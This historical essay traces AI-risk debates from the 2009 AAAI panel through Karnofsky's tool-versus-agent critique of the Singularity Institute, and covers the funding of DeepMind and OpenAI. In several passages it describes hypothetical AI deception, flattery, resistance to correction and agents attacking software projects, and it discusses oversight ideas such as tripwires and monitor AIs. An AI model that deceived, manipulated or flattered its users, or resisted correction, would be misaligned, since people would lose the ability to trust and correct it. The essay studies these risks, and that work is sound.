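Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in their August interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that the panel's experts were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. McAllester's group suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The group hoped to turn attention to problems that people could act on sooner.

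The group also supported research that would help if the sceptics were wrong. Members agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable, because they could reduce unexpected behaviour. Some wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion", partly to learn how likely each version of it was. This fits badly with the plan to reassure the public, because if nobody had defined the event well enough to estimate its likelihood, the group had little basis for announcing that it was unlikely.

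Horvitz and Selman did not give the explanation the group proposed to share. They came closest when they said that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress "somewhat disappointing". Slow progress was a good reason to think AGI was far away, but it had no bearing on whether AGI would be safe when it came. Horvitz and Selman described the worriers as lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers, and did not mention that Omohundro, a former computer science professor, had presented a technical argument at an AI conference the year before.

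The panel's full report seems never to have appeared. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* still described the final version as forthcoming when a book reprinted it in 2012, with comments by two people outside the panel. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought the report reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge was more relaxed and agreed with the panel about improving how people and computers work together. He expected more people to join the effort over time, mostly for happy reasons.

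The panel's shorter-term ideas were more specific. Members imagined malicious software that would study a person for a long time and then act in secret, and they wanted security researchers to prepare before criminals built it. They also asked for machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, which would help people find out whether a machine had learned the wrong goal.

### A front-page scare and a dissenting chairman

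Most people who heard of the panel learned of it from The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), which came out in July, before the interim report. The headline suggests nearly the opposite of the panel's main finding. Further down, the article says that the researchers "generally discounted" highly centralised superintelligences. They were more concerned about robots that kill, job losses, and criminals using synthetic speech to impersonate people. Mitchell said the meeting had changed his thinking, but mainly by making him want to speak out about the personal data that companies and others were collecting.

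Horvitz told the newspaper that technologists were "replacing religion" and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, a comparison IEEE Spectrum had made a year earlier. But he also thought computer scientists had to respond to fears of superintelligent machines, and the article mentions a high-security laboratory as a possible place for some research.

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, thought the article read like bad science fiction. But *The Singularity* (Fortnow, 2009) also describes a conversation with McAllester, who was sure that computers would eventually outthink people and thought they might do so within a couple of decades. McAllester expected that people would first find it easy to converse with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful. Later, a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same.

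McAllester had chaired the group whose interim report described "overall" scepticism about self-improving machines, but he strongly disagreed. Horvitz and Selman did not say how many other members dissented. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes McAllester calling such machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He also wrote that it was prudent to think about Friendly AI because nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and he recalled an estimate from John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, of between five and five hundred years.

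Fortnow did not expect a singularity, because he believed that people think in ways computers never can. One of his readers compared him to the 19th-century chemists who thought nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. People now converse easily with computers, so McAllester's first milestone arrived within the time he allowed.

Many computer scientists had not considered the question. *Machine Intelligence* (Myers 2009), a Forbes article on that year's Singularity Summit, quoted Ariel Rabkin, a third-year doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley. He said that AI comparable to people was very hard and nowhere close, and that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. His remark is good evidence of what his colleagues talked about, but weak evidence about the danger, because they had not discussed the argument and found a flaw in it.

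### Three and a half pages in the standard textbook

Russell taught at Berkeley too. His textbook with Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, was by far the most widely used in the field, and its third edition came out in 2009. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reproduces some of its passages on the risks of AI. Russell and Norvig gave a paragraph or two each to dangers such as unemployment and the misuse of AI, but three and a half pages to the possibility that success in AI might end the human race.

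They described three ways a system could go wrong. It could misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and fires back. It could have a badly chosen goal, so that a machine told to minimise human suffering might kill everyone because anyone left alive would suffer in some way. Or it could change for the worse as it learned, which they considered the most serious danger and the only one unique to AI.

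The third danger makes it hard to decide whether a machine's values should ever change. Russell and Norvig pointed out that a powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of its time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine that can revise its values might notice that people feel free to kill insects because insect brains are primitive, and apply the same reasoning to people. They cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro, and concluded that even a chess program needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

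Russell and Norvig did not fully adopt the Singularity Institute's position. They described the task as designing a system of "checks and balances" for AIs that change over time. In the comments on the LessWrong post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, one reader objected that this phrase usually refers to several parties restraining one another, whereas Yudkowsky saw the difficulty elsewhere. The reader concluded that Russell and Norvig had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or quietly disagreed with him, and that if they disagreed, they were probably right.

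### Twenty-one people at an AGI conference

The AGI conference in Washington in March 2009 attracted people who thought human-level AI was worth attempting. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) surveyed 21 of them in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. The others mostly worked for companies or independent research groups, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were doing AI research.

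The survey's 21 respondents estimated how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an AI passed the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person. They answered separately for an AI from an open-source project, the US military and a private company. Four put the chance above 60 per cent in all three cases, and the others' answers varied widely. The question covered any bad outcome for humanity, so these figures are not estimates of the risk of extinction. Several respondents were thinking mainly of people misusing the machine.

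According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI passing the test by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such forecasts, warned that people who attend a conference on AGI are probably more optimistic than most about its arrival. A 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, few of whom worked on AGI, supports this. In that poll, 41 per cent said computers would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would.

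Expertise didn't help the AGI researchers much in judging how far money would speed up their field. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year for it, they moved their forecasts by only a few years. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the survey, reported particular scepticism about spending heavily on only a few approaches. Companies have since made most of their progress in roughly this way, by spending heavily on neural networks and enormous amounts of computing.

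### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel had been the institute's director of research while it funded OpenCog. In October 2010 he wrote about his AI work on his blog, and readers influenced by the institute attacked him for it. One said that building an AGI without being completely sure it was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel (2010) answered them in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

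Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he rejected the stronger claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably cause human extinction. He called this claim the "Scary Idea". Since he couldn't find a clear argument for it, he put one together himself. The copy republished by IEET sets out four premises and his view of each.

| Premise | Goertzel's view |
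|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people | Fairly plausible, though great intelligence might bring some empathy with it |
| Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon lose them | Doubtful, because human values have kept changing and are fairly robust |
| Once an AGI was intelligent enough, it would probably improve itself very fast, and nobody could stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, which would take time |
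| Unless somebody had proved the AGI safe, its rapid improvement would probably end badly for people | Unknown, and experiments with early AGIs would help to answer it |

The conclusion holds only if the last two premises are very probable. If "highly likely" means 90 per cent, the chance of rapid improvement and the chance that it ends badly would each have to be about 95 per cent, since 0.95 × 0.95 is roughly 0.90. If each is 50 per cent, the result is only 25 per cent. Goertzel's doubts are therefore enough to defeat the Scary Idea as he defined it. But a 25 per cent chance of extinction would still justify great caution, and this figure leaves out disasters without rapid self-improvement.

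Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real machine would depend on current physics, which scientists might revise. Nobody knew how to turn "friendly" into a goal precise enough for a proof. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

Goertzel proposed that researchers build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study how they thought and behaved. They would use the results to develop a theory of AGI ethics, and humanity could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. But later in the essay he wrote that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress, which, if true, means a pause was never a realistic choice.

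### What his critics answered

LessWrong readers argued about the essay under the heading *Ben Goertzel* (2010). Several tried to find the clear statement of the argument that Goertzel had asked for, and offered Yudkowsky's 44-page chapter and a list of blog posts. One critic had read nearly all of the posts and still wanted a single well-organised argument. Another reader was puzzled by the complaint, because Goertzel's reconstruction matched what he had been reading on the site. Goertzel was right that the institute had failed to write its case down in one place. An outsider could reasonably have given up after an evening's reading, though the argument might still have been correct.

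One commenter thought Goertzel had misstated the premise about values. The worry was mainly that programmers would fail to give an AGI human values, rather than that an AGI with those values would later drift away from them. Goertzel partly agreed, since he had called human values "nebulous and fuzzy" and thought an AGI would learn them best by living among people. He saw this as a reason to experiment, but the commenter thought it called for extra care.

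Others discussed whether a very intelligent machine would cooperate with people out of self-interest. Economists have shown that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because the better side can specialise. A reader named Nesov replied that this argument only compares trading with people to ignoring them, while a machine could also use their matter for something else. If the atoms in a worker could become equipment that produced a hundred times as much, the machine would gain more by converting them than by trading.

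The best reply for Goertzel's side came from a commenter who suggested that too little rigour would guarantee disaster, but too much would guarantee that a less careful project finished first. Another commenter proposed, as a compromise, that researchers build AGIs somewhat more intelligent than people, stop them from improving themselves, and use them to help design a safe successor.

Muehlhauser took up the argument after he became the institute's director. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), he and Goertzel agreed that AGI far more capable than people would probably arrive within a century or two. Muehlhauser thought it would almost certainly aim at something people did not want, because human wishes are complex and people don't fully understand them. Goertzel accused him of stretching a claim by Bostrom, who had said that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve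 many different final goals, which is weaker than saying every agent will pursue them.

Goertzel saw safety as part of his own job. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and Pitt accepted that no method was likely to guarantee a friendly AGI, but looked for ways to improve the odds without holding back the research.

### Legg's Halloween forecast

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, was more worried than Goertzel and also wanted to build AGI. On 31 October 2009 he spoke to about fifty people in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reported his last slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a quadrillion operations a second, researchers would have powerful learning algorithms for deep networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how brains learn from rewards. Many groups would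 then be working on brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster. He expected nobody to have a practical theory of Friendly AI by then.

The programs of the day gave little sign of this. One that Legg cited could learn noughts and crosses and a simple version of Pac-Man, and its developers were starting to teach it draughts. His forecast depended on trends in computing and brain research, and a sceptic could reasonably distrust it after fifty years of failed predictions. Deep networks did become powerful, although most of today's systems do not closely copy the brain. There was still no accepted theory of Friendly AI when the 2020s began.

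Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute about what to do. He thought relying on one provably correct design was almost certain to fail. He wanted an organisation that would fund several AGI teams, drop those that made no progress, and concentrate on safety once a team was getting close to AGI. In 2011 he called AI his greatest worry for the century, but said nobody had a good estimate of the chance that it would cause human extinction soon after reaching human level, which might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent. He also said it was hard to make something safe before knowing how it would work.

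### "From outside AI"

In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk about five years after the panel met, Selman recalled that the members had felt no great urgency because the warnings "came from outside AI" and seemed alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. By the time of the talk, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds.

Selman thought the main cause was that computers were starting to see and hear. For decades, researchers had built programs that could plan and reason, assuming that something else would supply information about their surroundings. In his view, even Stanley, a driverless car from 2005, had driven "blind". Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to those older methods. The advance came from neural networks. Selman admitted that researchers had not predicted it and that many had given up on the technique.

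His account suggests that the panel had been confident because progress was slow. That was real evidence about timing, and the members reasonably changed their view when progress sped up. But whether machines can see and hear has no bearing on whether one with the wrong goal would resist correction. The arguments about that had not changed since 2008, and the panel had published no answer to them.

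The panel seems to have judged the warnings by the reputation of the people giving them. Reputation can be a sensible guide for a busy person, but the panel had months, and members such as Craig Boutilier and Michael Wellman were experts on the theory of rational choice that Omohundro had used. They could have checked his reasoning themselves, and may have done so in private, since the interim report is only a summary. Some of the warnings came from within AI. McAllester was on the panel, Legg had a doctorate in the subject, and Russell and Norvig had written the standard textbook.

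Selman did not offer a plan to go with his new view. He pointed out that biologists in 1975 could physically contain their experiments, while AI researchers would find it much harder to restrict technologies with many ordinary uses, such as face recognition. He suggested building in safeguards, either by proving limits on a system's behaviour or by having a separate AI watch it. The first suggestion resembles the verification research the panel had supported in 2009.

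### What later surveys found

AI researchers' opinions changed slowly at first. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* summarises the answers 37 experts gave Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2035, but most seem to have found it implausible that such AI would cause human extinction. In *Is AI scary?*, Dechter (2013) wrote that he was "not remotely worried" after spending many months trying to create an AI algorithm.

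Some of the field's leaders later accepted much of the case. Bengio, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, argues that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention. He adds that an AI could be extremely dangerous without being better than people at everything, because it could manipulate or pay them to do what it couldn't do itself.

In much larger surveys of researchers by AI Impacts, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 1,714 answers to that question. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 responded. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

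The change in opinion about risk is harder to measure, because the 2009 panel never said what probability it meant by "low likelihood". Some members might have used the phrase for a 10 per cent chance.

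## Why did some donors fund the work when GiveWell would not recommend it?

GiveWell recommended charities based on evidence that their programmes worked, and the Singularity Institute had very little of it. Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel gave the institute money anyway, apparently for quite different reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote GiveWell's criticism of the institute, later changed his mind about AI risk and helped direct far more money to work on the problem than the institute had in those years.

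### GiveWell's first answer

Several of GiveWell's followers had asked about the institute, and Karnofsky answered them in a short blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it was a shame that many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He knew about the issue only from two blogs and from talking to Michael Vassar, the institute's president, so he planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

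In the comments, Karnofsky wrote that a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 per cent would be worth a lot of investment. But it bothered him that the arguments for existential risk charities would have sounded equally good whatever the facts were. If a case for giving doesn't depend on who will do the work or what they plan to do, learning about them can't weaken it.

Karnofsky did not object to a small probability in itself. He said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, replied that donors didn't need an exact probability. He had no idea how likely the copper market was to do very well in thirty years, but he was sure the chance was at least one in a thousand, and a lower limit like that can be enough to act on. Karnofsky answered that he could not set even a lower limit on the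 institute's chance of success. Beckstead's method works for copper because markets have a history, but nobody had ever tried to make a superintelligent machine safe.

### The argument about Google Maps

In May 2011 Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone, with Dario Amodei on the call, and then emailed each other for six weeks. In their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He compared humanity to a patient with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even if the search seems premature. He also thought AGI had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years. Karnofsky thought that estimate sounded reasonable, so their disagreement was not mainly about timing.

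Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do useful work so early, and compared it to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn preferred to compare the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought this assumed too much, since there might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like the one they imagined, and the steps they thought would defuse it might set it off.

By email, Karnofsky described the kind of AGI he expected, which he modelled on Google Maps. The user would state a goal, and the program would predict the results of each possible action, score them, and display the best plan with an explanation. It would never carry out the plan. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect the two, and he thought doing so was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person.

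Tallinn replied that a trivial "master" program could turn such an adviser into something that acts, by repeatedly querying it for the best next step and then taking that step. He imagined one that kept querying which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. He also expected rival owners to be under pressure not to leave their machines idle while people read the advice.

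Karnofsky agreed that his Google Maps AGI would be dangerous, but he thought the danger would come from its owner. A greedy person could use it to design superweapons, and would have no interest in research on Friendly AI. Tallinn noted that, for this picture to hold, the first AGI would have to be an adviser and have no side effects, and nobody could use it to build another kind of AGI. If these three conditions were independent, Karnofsky would need to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each to be 99 per cent sure of all three. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position. He thought it most likely that people with narrow AI tools would make the institute's work obsolete before any AGI existed.

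### Three objections to the plan

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) published the full criticism in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. GiveWell made the decision, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments.

He first objected to running any all-powerful machine that maximises a goal, however carefully the goal was chosen. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if the institute had a formal argument that its AGI was Friendly and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. The programmers might have written the goal down wrongly, or correctly but without seeing that it was a terrible one. The machine might also have a flawed picture of the world that caused no trouble until it had changed the world a great deal. By the institute's own reasoning, one small mistake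 could be fatal, and the builders would have no chance to learn from experiments.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best achieve some result. A tool then shows people its calculation, while an agent carries out the action. He observed that nearly all software could run as a tool. For example, Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its best answers with a score for each. He thought a tool would have no reason to trick anyone, because it wouldn't be trying to bring anything about. He also thought people could use a tool AGI to study how to make a safe agent, and that it might quickly outdo all earlier research on Friendliness.

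He complained that the institute's writings simply assumed AGI would be an agent. When supporters referred him to Omohundro's paper on the basic AI drives, he found the same assumption in its first lines, which define an AI as a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them.

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on more assumptions than it appeared to. AGI had to arrive in a sudden jump, before narrow tools had changed the world or made people much better at preparing for it. Its intelligence also had to be separable from its friendliness. He argued that programmers judged Apple's assistant Siri intelligent when it was helpful, so a successful AGI might already have much of the friendliness built in. He put the chance at over 90 per cent that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or nonsensical.

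His two figures imply less than a 10 per cent chance that the theory would matter and less than a 10 per cent chance that a machine built on it would turn out well. Multiplied together, they give less than 1 per cent, but many people would accept such odds when extinction is at stake. His more damaging argument was that the work might do harm. He thought it would probably have no effect, but that any effect would be to increase the risk by encouraging people to build agents. If he was right, the higher the stakes, the more harm a donation could be expected to do.

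Karnofsky mentioned more familiar doubts but did not rely on them, such as that AGI might be far away or might prefer to negotiate with people. Another was that AGI might be unable to get rid of people even if it were much more intelligent, just as humans have not managed to get rid of mosquitoes in many places where they would like to. He wrote that if these had been the only objections, he would have found the institute's case strong.

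### A thin record

Since the institute could not point to past results, Karnofsky looked at the people and how they worked. They had written a great deal without clearly answering his three objections. They had few impressive endorsements, no commercial products and no clear targets for judging their success. They wanted to develop Friendly AI before anyone else could build AGI, but seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and similar projects.

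He was especially unhappy that the staff seemed to consider themselves more rational than other people. He had read most of Yudkowsky's Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he didn't think they showed that their author was unusually rational, just as writing enjoyable essays about basketball doesn't show that someone can play it. He worried that the staff's belief that they were more rational let them blame other people's poor reasoning when an argument failed to persuade, rather than improve the argument.

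The 2009 theft also troubled him. It had cost the institute 22 per cent of that year's budget, and he had seen no public explanation that satisfied him. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, which holds money for charity until the donor recommends where to send it.

Karnofsky also praised the staff's sincerity and thought the new management was an improvement. He considered existential risk a promising area for philanthropy and planned to look into it further.

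### What Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser answered

Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, read a draft of the criticism. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past management, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky counted this response strongly in the institute's favour.

In his reply on tools and agents, Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and that danger could return once someone turned it into a program. The program needs some rule for choosing what to tell the user. If it picks the explanation that leaves the user happiest, it might do best by persuading them to take drugs. If it aims at a good outcome, it might lie to get the user to bring it about. Even honest advice may be impossible to check. A program might report that a certain DNA sequence makes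 a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm this just by reading its reasons.

Yudkowsky also rejected the charge of negligence. Good, McCarthy, Minsky and Vinge had all thought about dangerous machines, and none of them had treated Karnofsky's tool AI as the obvious answer. Most software also acts without human approval. Factory robots, trading programs and the stability control in a car do so because asking a person would be too slow. He thought the world would need specialists who could see how the mathematics of an AI design might go wrong, whichever design turned out to be safest, and the institute existed to train them.

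Muehlhauser added that people would want agents because they would be more powerful than tools. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. He answered the third objection with a simpler argument that didn't require a sudden jump. Machines would eventually do most tasks and wouldn't necessarily do what people want, but research could improve the odds, so people should start on it. He said the institute had concentrated on attracting supporters because a proper research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year. This explanation was reasonable, but donors still had little research by which to judge the institute.

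Commenters on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012) discussed the theft further. One reader's friend, who was studying accounting, said he would never give to a charity without an outside audit. Muehlhauser answered that he was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit the books, and that finding a firm to do the audit for free was around number 27 on his list of urgent tasks. Yudkowsky wrote that the board had known that reporting the theft would put donors off but reported it anyway, partly because donors deserved honesty and partly to stop the thief from moving on to other charities.

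Karnofsky replied that the broader the institute's mission was, the more impressive its team should be. A reader then asked him what sort of organisation would be impressive enough, and how likely one was to appear within ten years if donors put their money in a fund instead. The question mattered because his advice to wait made sense only if something better was likely to come along.

### What Karnofsky took back

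Karnofsky explained why he changed his mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had first heard about AI risk in 2007, and for years he gave the most weight to the fact that so few relevant experts endorsed the institute's arguments. He assumed that computer scientists had strong objections but weren't bothering to publish them. By 2012 his best guess was that the objection concerned the distinction between tools and agents.

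In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and began to meet people who worked in AI. Many of their colleagues were uninterested in AI risk, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In 2009, AAAI's panel had likewise called radical outcomes unlikely without publishing an argument.

Karnofsky was most surprised by the reception of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more clearly, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 finally convinced him.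 In a shorter account, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky concluded that no academic field could be considered the home of expertise on AI risk.

He also had technical reasons for becoming less confident in tools. Deep neural networks were very hard to interpret, so people might not be able to follow a tool's reasoning as he had hoped. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. He had known in 2012 that both problems were possible but had thought them unlikely.

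Karnofsky still partly held to the distinction between tools and agents. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), GiveWell still considered it plausible that advanced tools would come before agents and change the situation. But it judged the risks plausible enough to prepare for. It had asked senior computer scientists for sophisticated arguments against preparing, and found the ones it saw largely unconvincing.

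The same overview made a weaker argument from an open letter on AI safety that many researchers had signed. If the signatories were worried about losing control of AI, that was a reason for concern. If they had signed without meaning to support that worry, it suggested that they hadn't thought about it, which GiveWell also took as a reason for concern. Since GiveWell drew the same conclusion either way, the letter is weak evidence of the danger.

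Karnofsky's opinion of the people changed too. In a conversation with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in January 2014, he learned that they did not rely on tiny probabilities. Their institute had also become better run. Karnofsky wondered whether his social life had influenced him, since he now shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and then joined Karnofsky's staff, but he thought this was a minor factor. Outsiders may give his social ties more weight, but his main reason doesn't depend on them, because anyone could check whether AI researchers had published a good rebuttal.

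He still saw some value in his 2012 standards. He thought that organisations do better when they can try something, see the result and adjust, and that many people worried about AI paid too little attention to this. He also stood by his complaints about how the institute had been run, which Muehlhauser had largely accepted.

In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority that year for Open Philanthropy, which had begun as a project inside GiveWell. He called the cause extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably possible to make progress on. The Singularity Institute had been telling donors similar things about the cause's importance and neglect since before 2010.

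### Tools that people turned into agents

For several years, Karnofsky's picture of AI looked more accurate than his critics'. The first widely used language models only answered questions. They could write an essay or explain a contract without having any lasting goal, and people decided what to do with the answer. Someone who had read only Omohundro would not have expected machines with such broad abilities to be so passive.

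Then developers connected the models to other software. The model outputs an instruction, such as to run a program or open a web page. The other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model outputs the next instruction. This closely resembles the "master" program that Tallinn described in 2011, and he was right that it would be easy to write. Karnofsky was wrong to think that people wouldn't be tempted to build one. Companies now sell AI agents because customers want the work done, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities.

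Karnofsky had also argued in those emails that people usually build superhuman programs by working out the method themselves, as they had with chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned chess by playing against itself and beat the best conventional program.

He was more accurate about how the change would happen. In 2012 he suggested letting a tool skip particular human checks once experience had shown that those steps worked. Many programmers use coding agents in roughly this way, approving each command at first and later letting the agent run routine ones by itself. But people don't always wait for good evidence before dropping a check. In AISI's July 2026 test, agents with open internet access and reduced safeguards attacked real software projects.

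Yudkowsky's warning that a tool's explanations could mislead its user also looks sound, though Karnofsky saw no reason why they would. Language models flatter people even when they only answer questions. This comes from training on human approval and doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone.

The distinction between tools and agents still matters for safety, because an agent can do harm before anyone has read its plan. But it describes how people use a system more than what kind of system it is. People can use the same model as either a tool or an agent, so building tools first gave them some time to study AI but no lasting protection from agents.

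### Why Tallinn paid

Tallinn had programmed computers for most of his life, and told Karnofsky that the institute was the first group to make him aware of the problem. He was convinced by the effect of human intelligence on the planet over the past 100,000 years. People had wiped out many species as a side effect of pursuing other things. He found it hard to imagine that machines as far above us as we are above insects would leave the world much as it was. He therefore thought the burden of proof lay with those who said the institute's work could not be useful.

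Tallinn supported the institute but had reservations. He admitted that he knew little about its research, and thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He wanted more practical tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AGI if it started to behave abnormally. He also said that the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing.

Much of Tallinn's disagreement with Karnofsky came from the different decisions they faced. GiveWell advised members of the public, who relied on it to check that a charity worked. Tallinn was spending his own money and could back people on his own judgement. He knew of only two to five groups, depending on how he counted, that took the danger from AI seriously. He wanted many more with different approaches, so a flawed organisation could be worth funding.

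Open Philanthropy describes Tallinn as a major donor to the Singularity Institute who went on to co-found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute organised the Puerto Rico conference that helped to change Karnofsky's mind, so Tallinn's support contributed to that change, though through a new organisation rather than the one he and Karnofsky had argued about. After the conference, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, about ten times the annual budget of the former Singularity Institute, and Open Philanthropy added more.

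### Why Thiel paid

Thiel's reasons are harder to establish. He had been the institute's most important donor since the matching drive of 2005–06, and supporters cited him as proof that impressive people took it seriously. But Karnofsky could find no public statement in which Thiel endorsed the institute's specific views, and he suspected from watching Thiel at the Summits that he disagreed with them. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Karnofsky thought he might be paying for the Summits, or for ambitious technology, rather than for research on Friendly AI.

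Thiel's later remarks fit this reading. In a private lecture in September 2025, he said the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, someone like Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports on recordings of the lecture.

But Yudkowsky's views had also changed. When Thiel began giving, the institute planned to build a superhuman AI and make it safe, which someone who wanted faster progress could sincerely support. By 2025, Yudkowsky wanted the world to stop trying to build superhuman AI. Thiel may have kept roughly the same view throughout while Yudkowsky moved away from it.

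### A conversation about chess

The 2010 Summit, which Karnofsky planned to attend, took place in San Francisco in August. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting DeepMind, spoke there. They had trouble selling their plan to investors. According to McDowell (2026), Hassabis told investors that step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to use it to solve everything else, and he recalls that people were "quite confused".

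Thiel was a more promising prospect because he had funded discussion of superhuman AI for years, and Yudkowsky introduced the founders to him. According to Business Insider, Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel at a party at Thiel's house and knew that he loved chess. At the party, Hassabis talked about chess instead of his company, in particular about the bishop and the knight, which players value equally although their strengths are very different. Thiel agreed to meet him, Legg and their co-founder Mustafa Suleyman the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million.

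That was nine times the $250,000 that Thiel had given the institute in the year before February 2011. One was an investment and the other a gift, so the comparison doesn't measure how much he cared about each. Still, the biggest sum from this circle at the time went to people building AGI. Tallinn's investment fund joined later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which worried some people in Silicon Valley. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. That December the two men and several others announced OpenAI, and Thiel was one of its first backers. The email became public years later through Musk's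 lawsuit against OpenAI.

Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, also gave OpenAI $30 million. In *History's most important century*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked him whether he regretted the grant. Amodei, who in 2011 had doubted that there was a danger to avert, worked at OpenAI before he left to co-found Anthropic.

### Did the warnings bring the danger closer?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone would discuss the subject, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman meant this as praise, but he was also teasing one of his company's fiercest critics, so "more than anyone" needn't be taken literally. Still, he was there when OpenAI began, and his claims about interest in AGI and DeepMind's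 funding fit what is known about Legg and Thiel.

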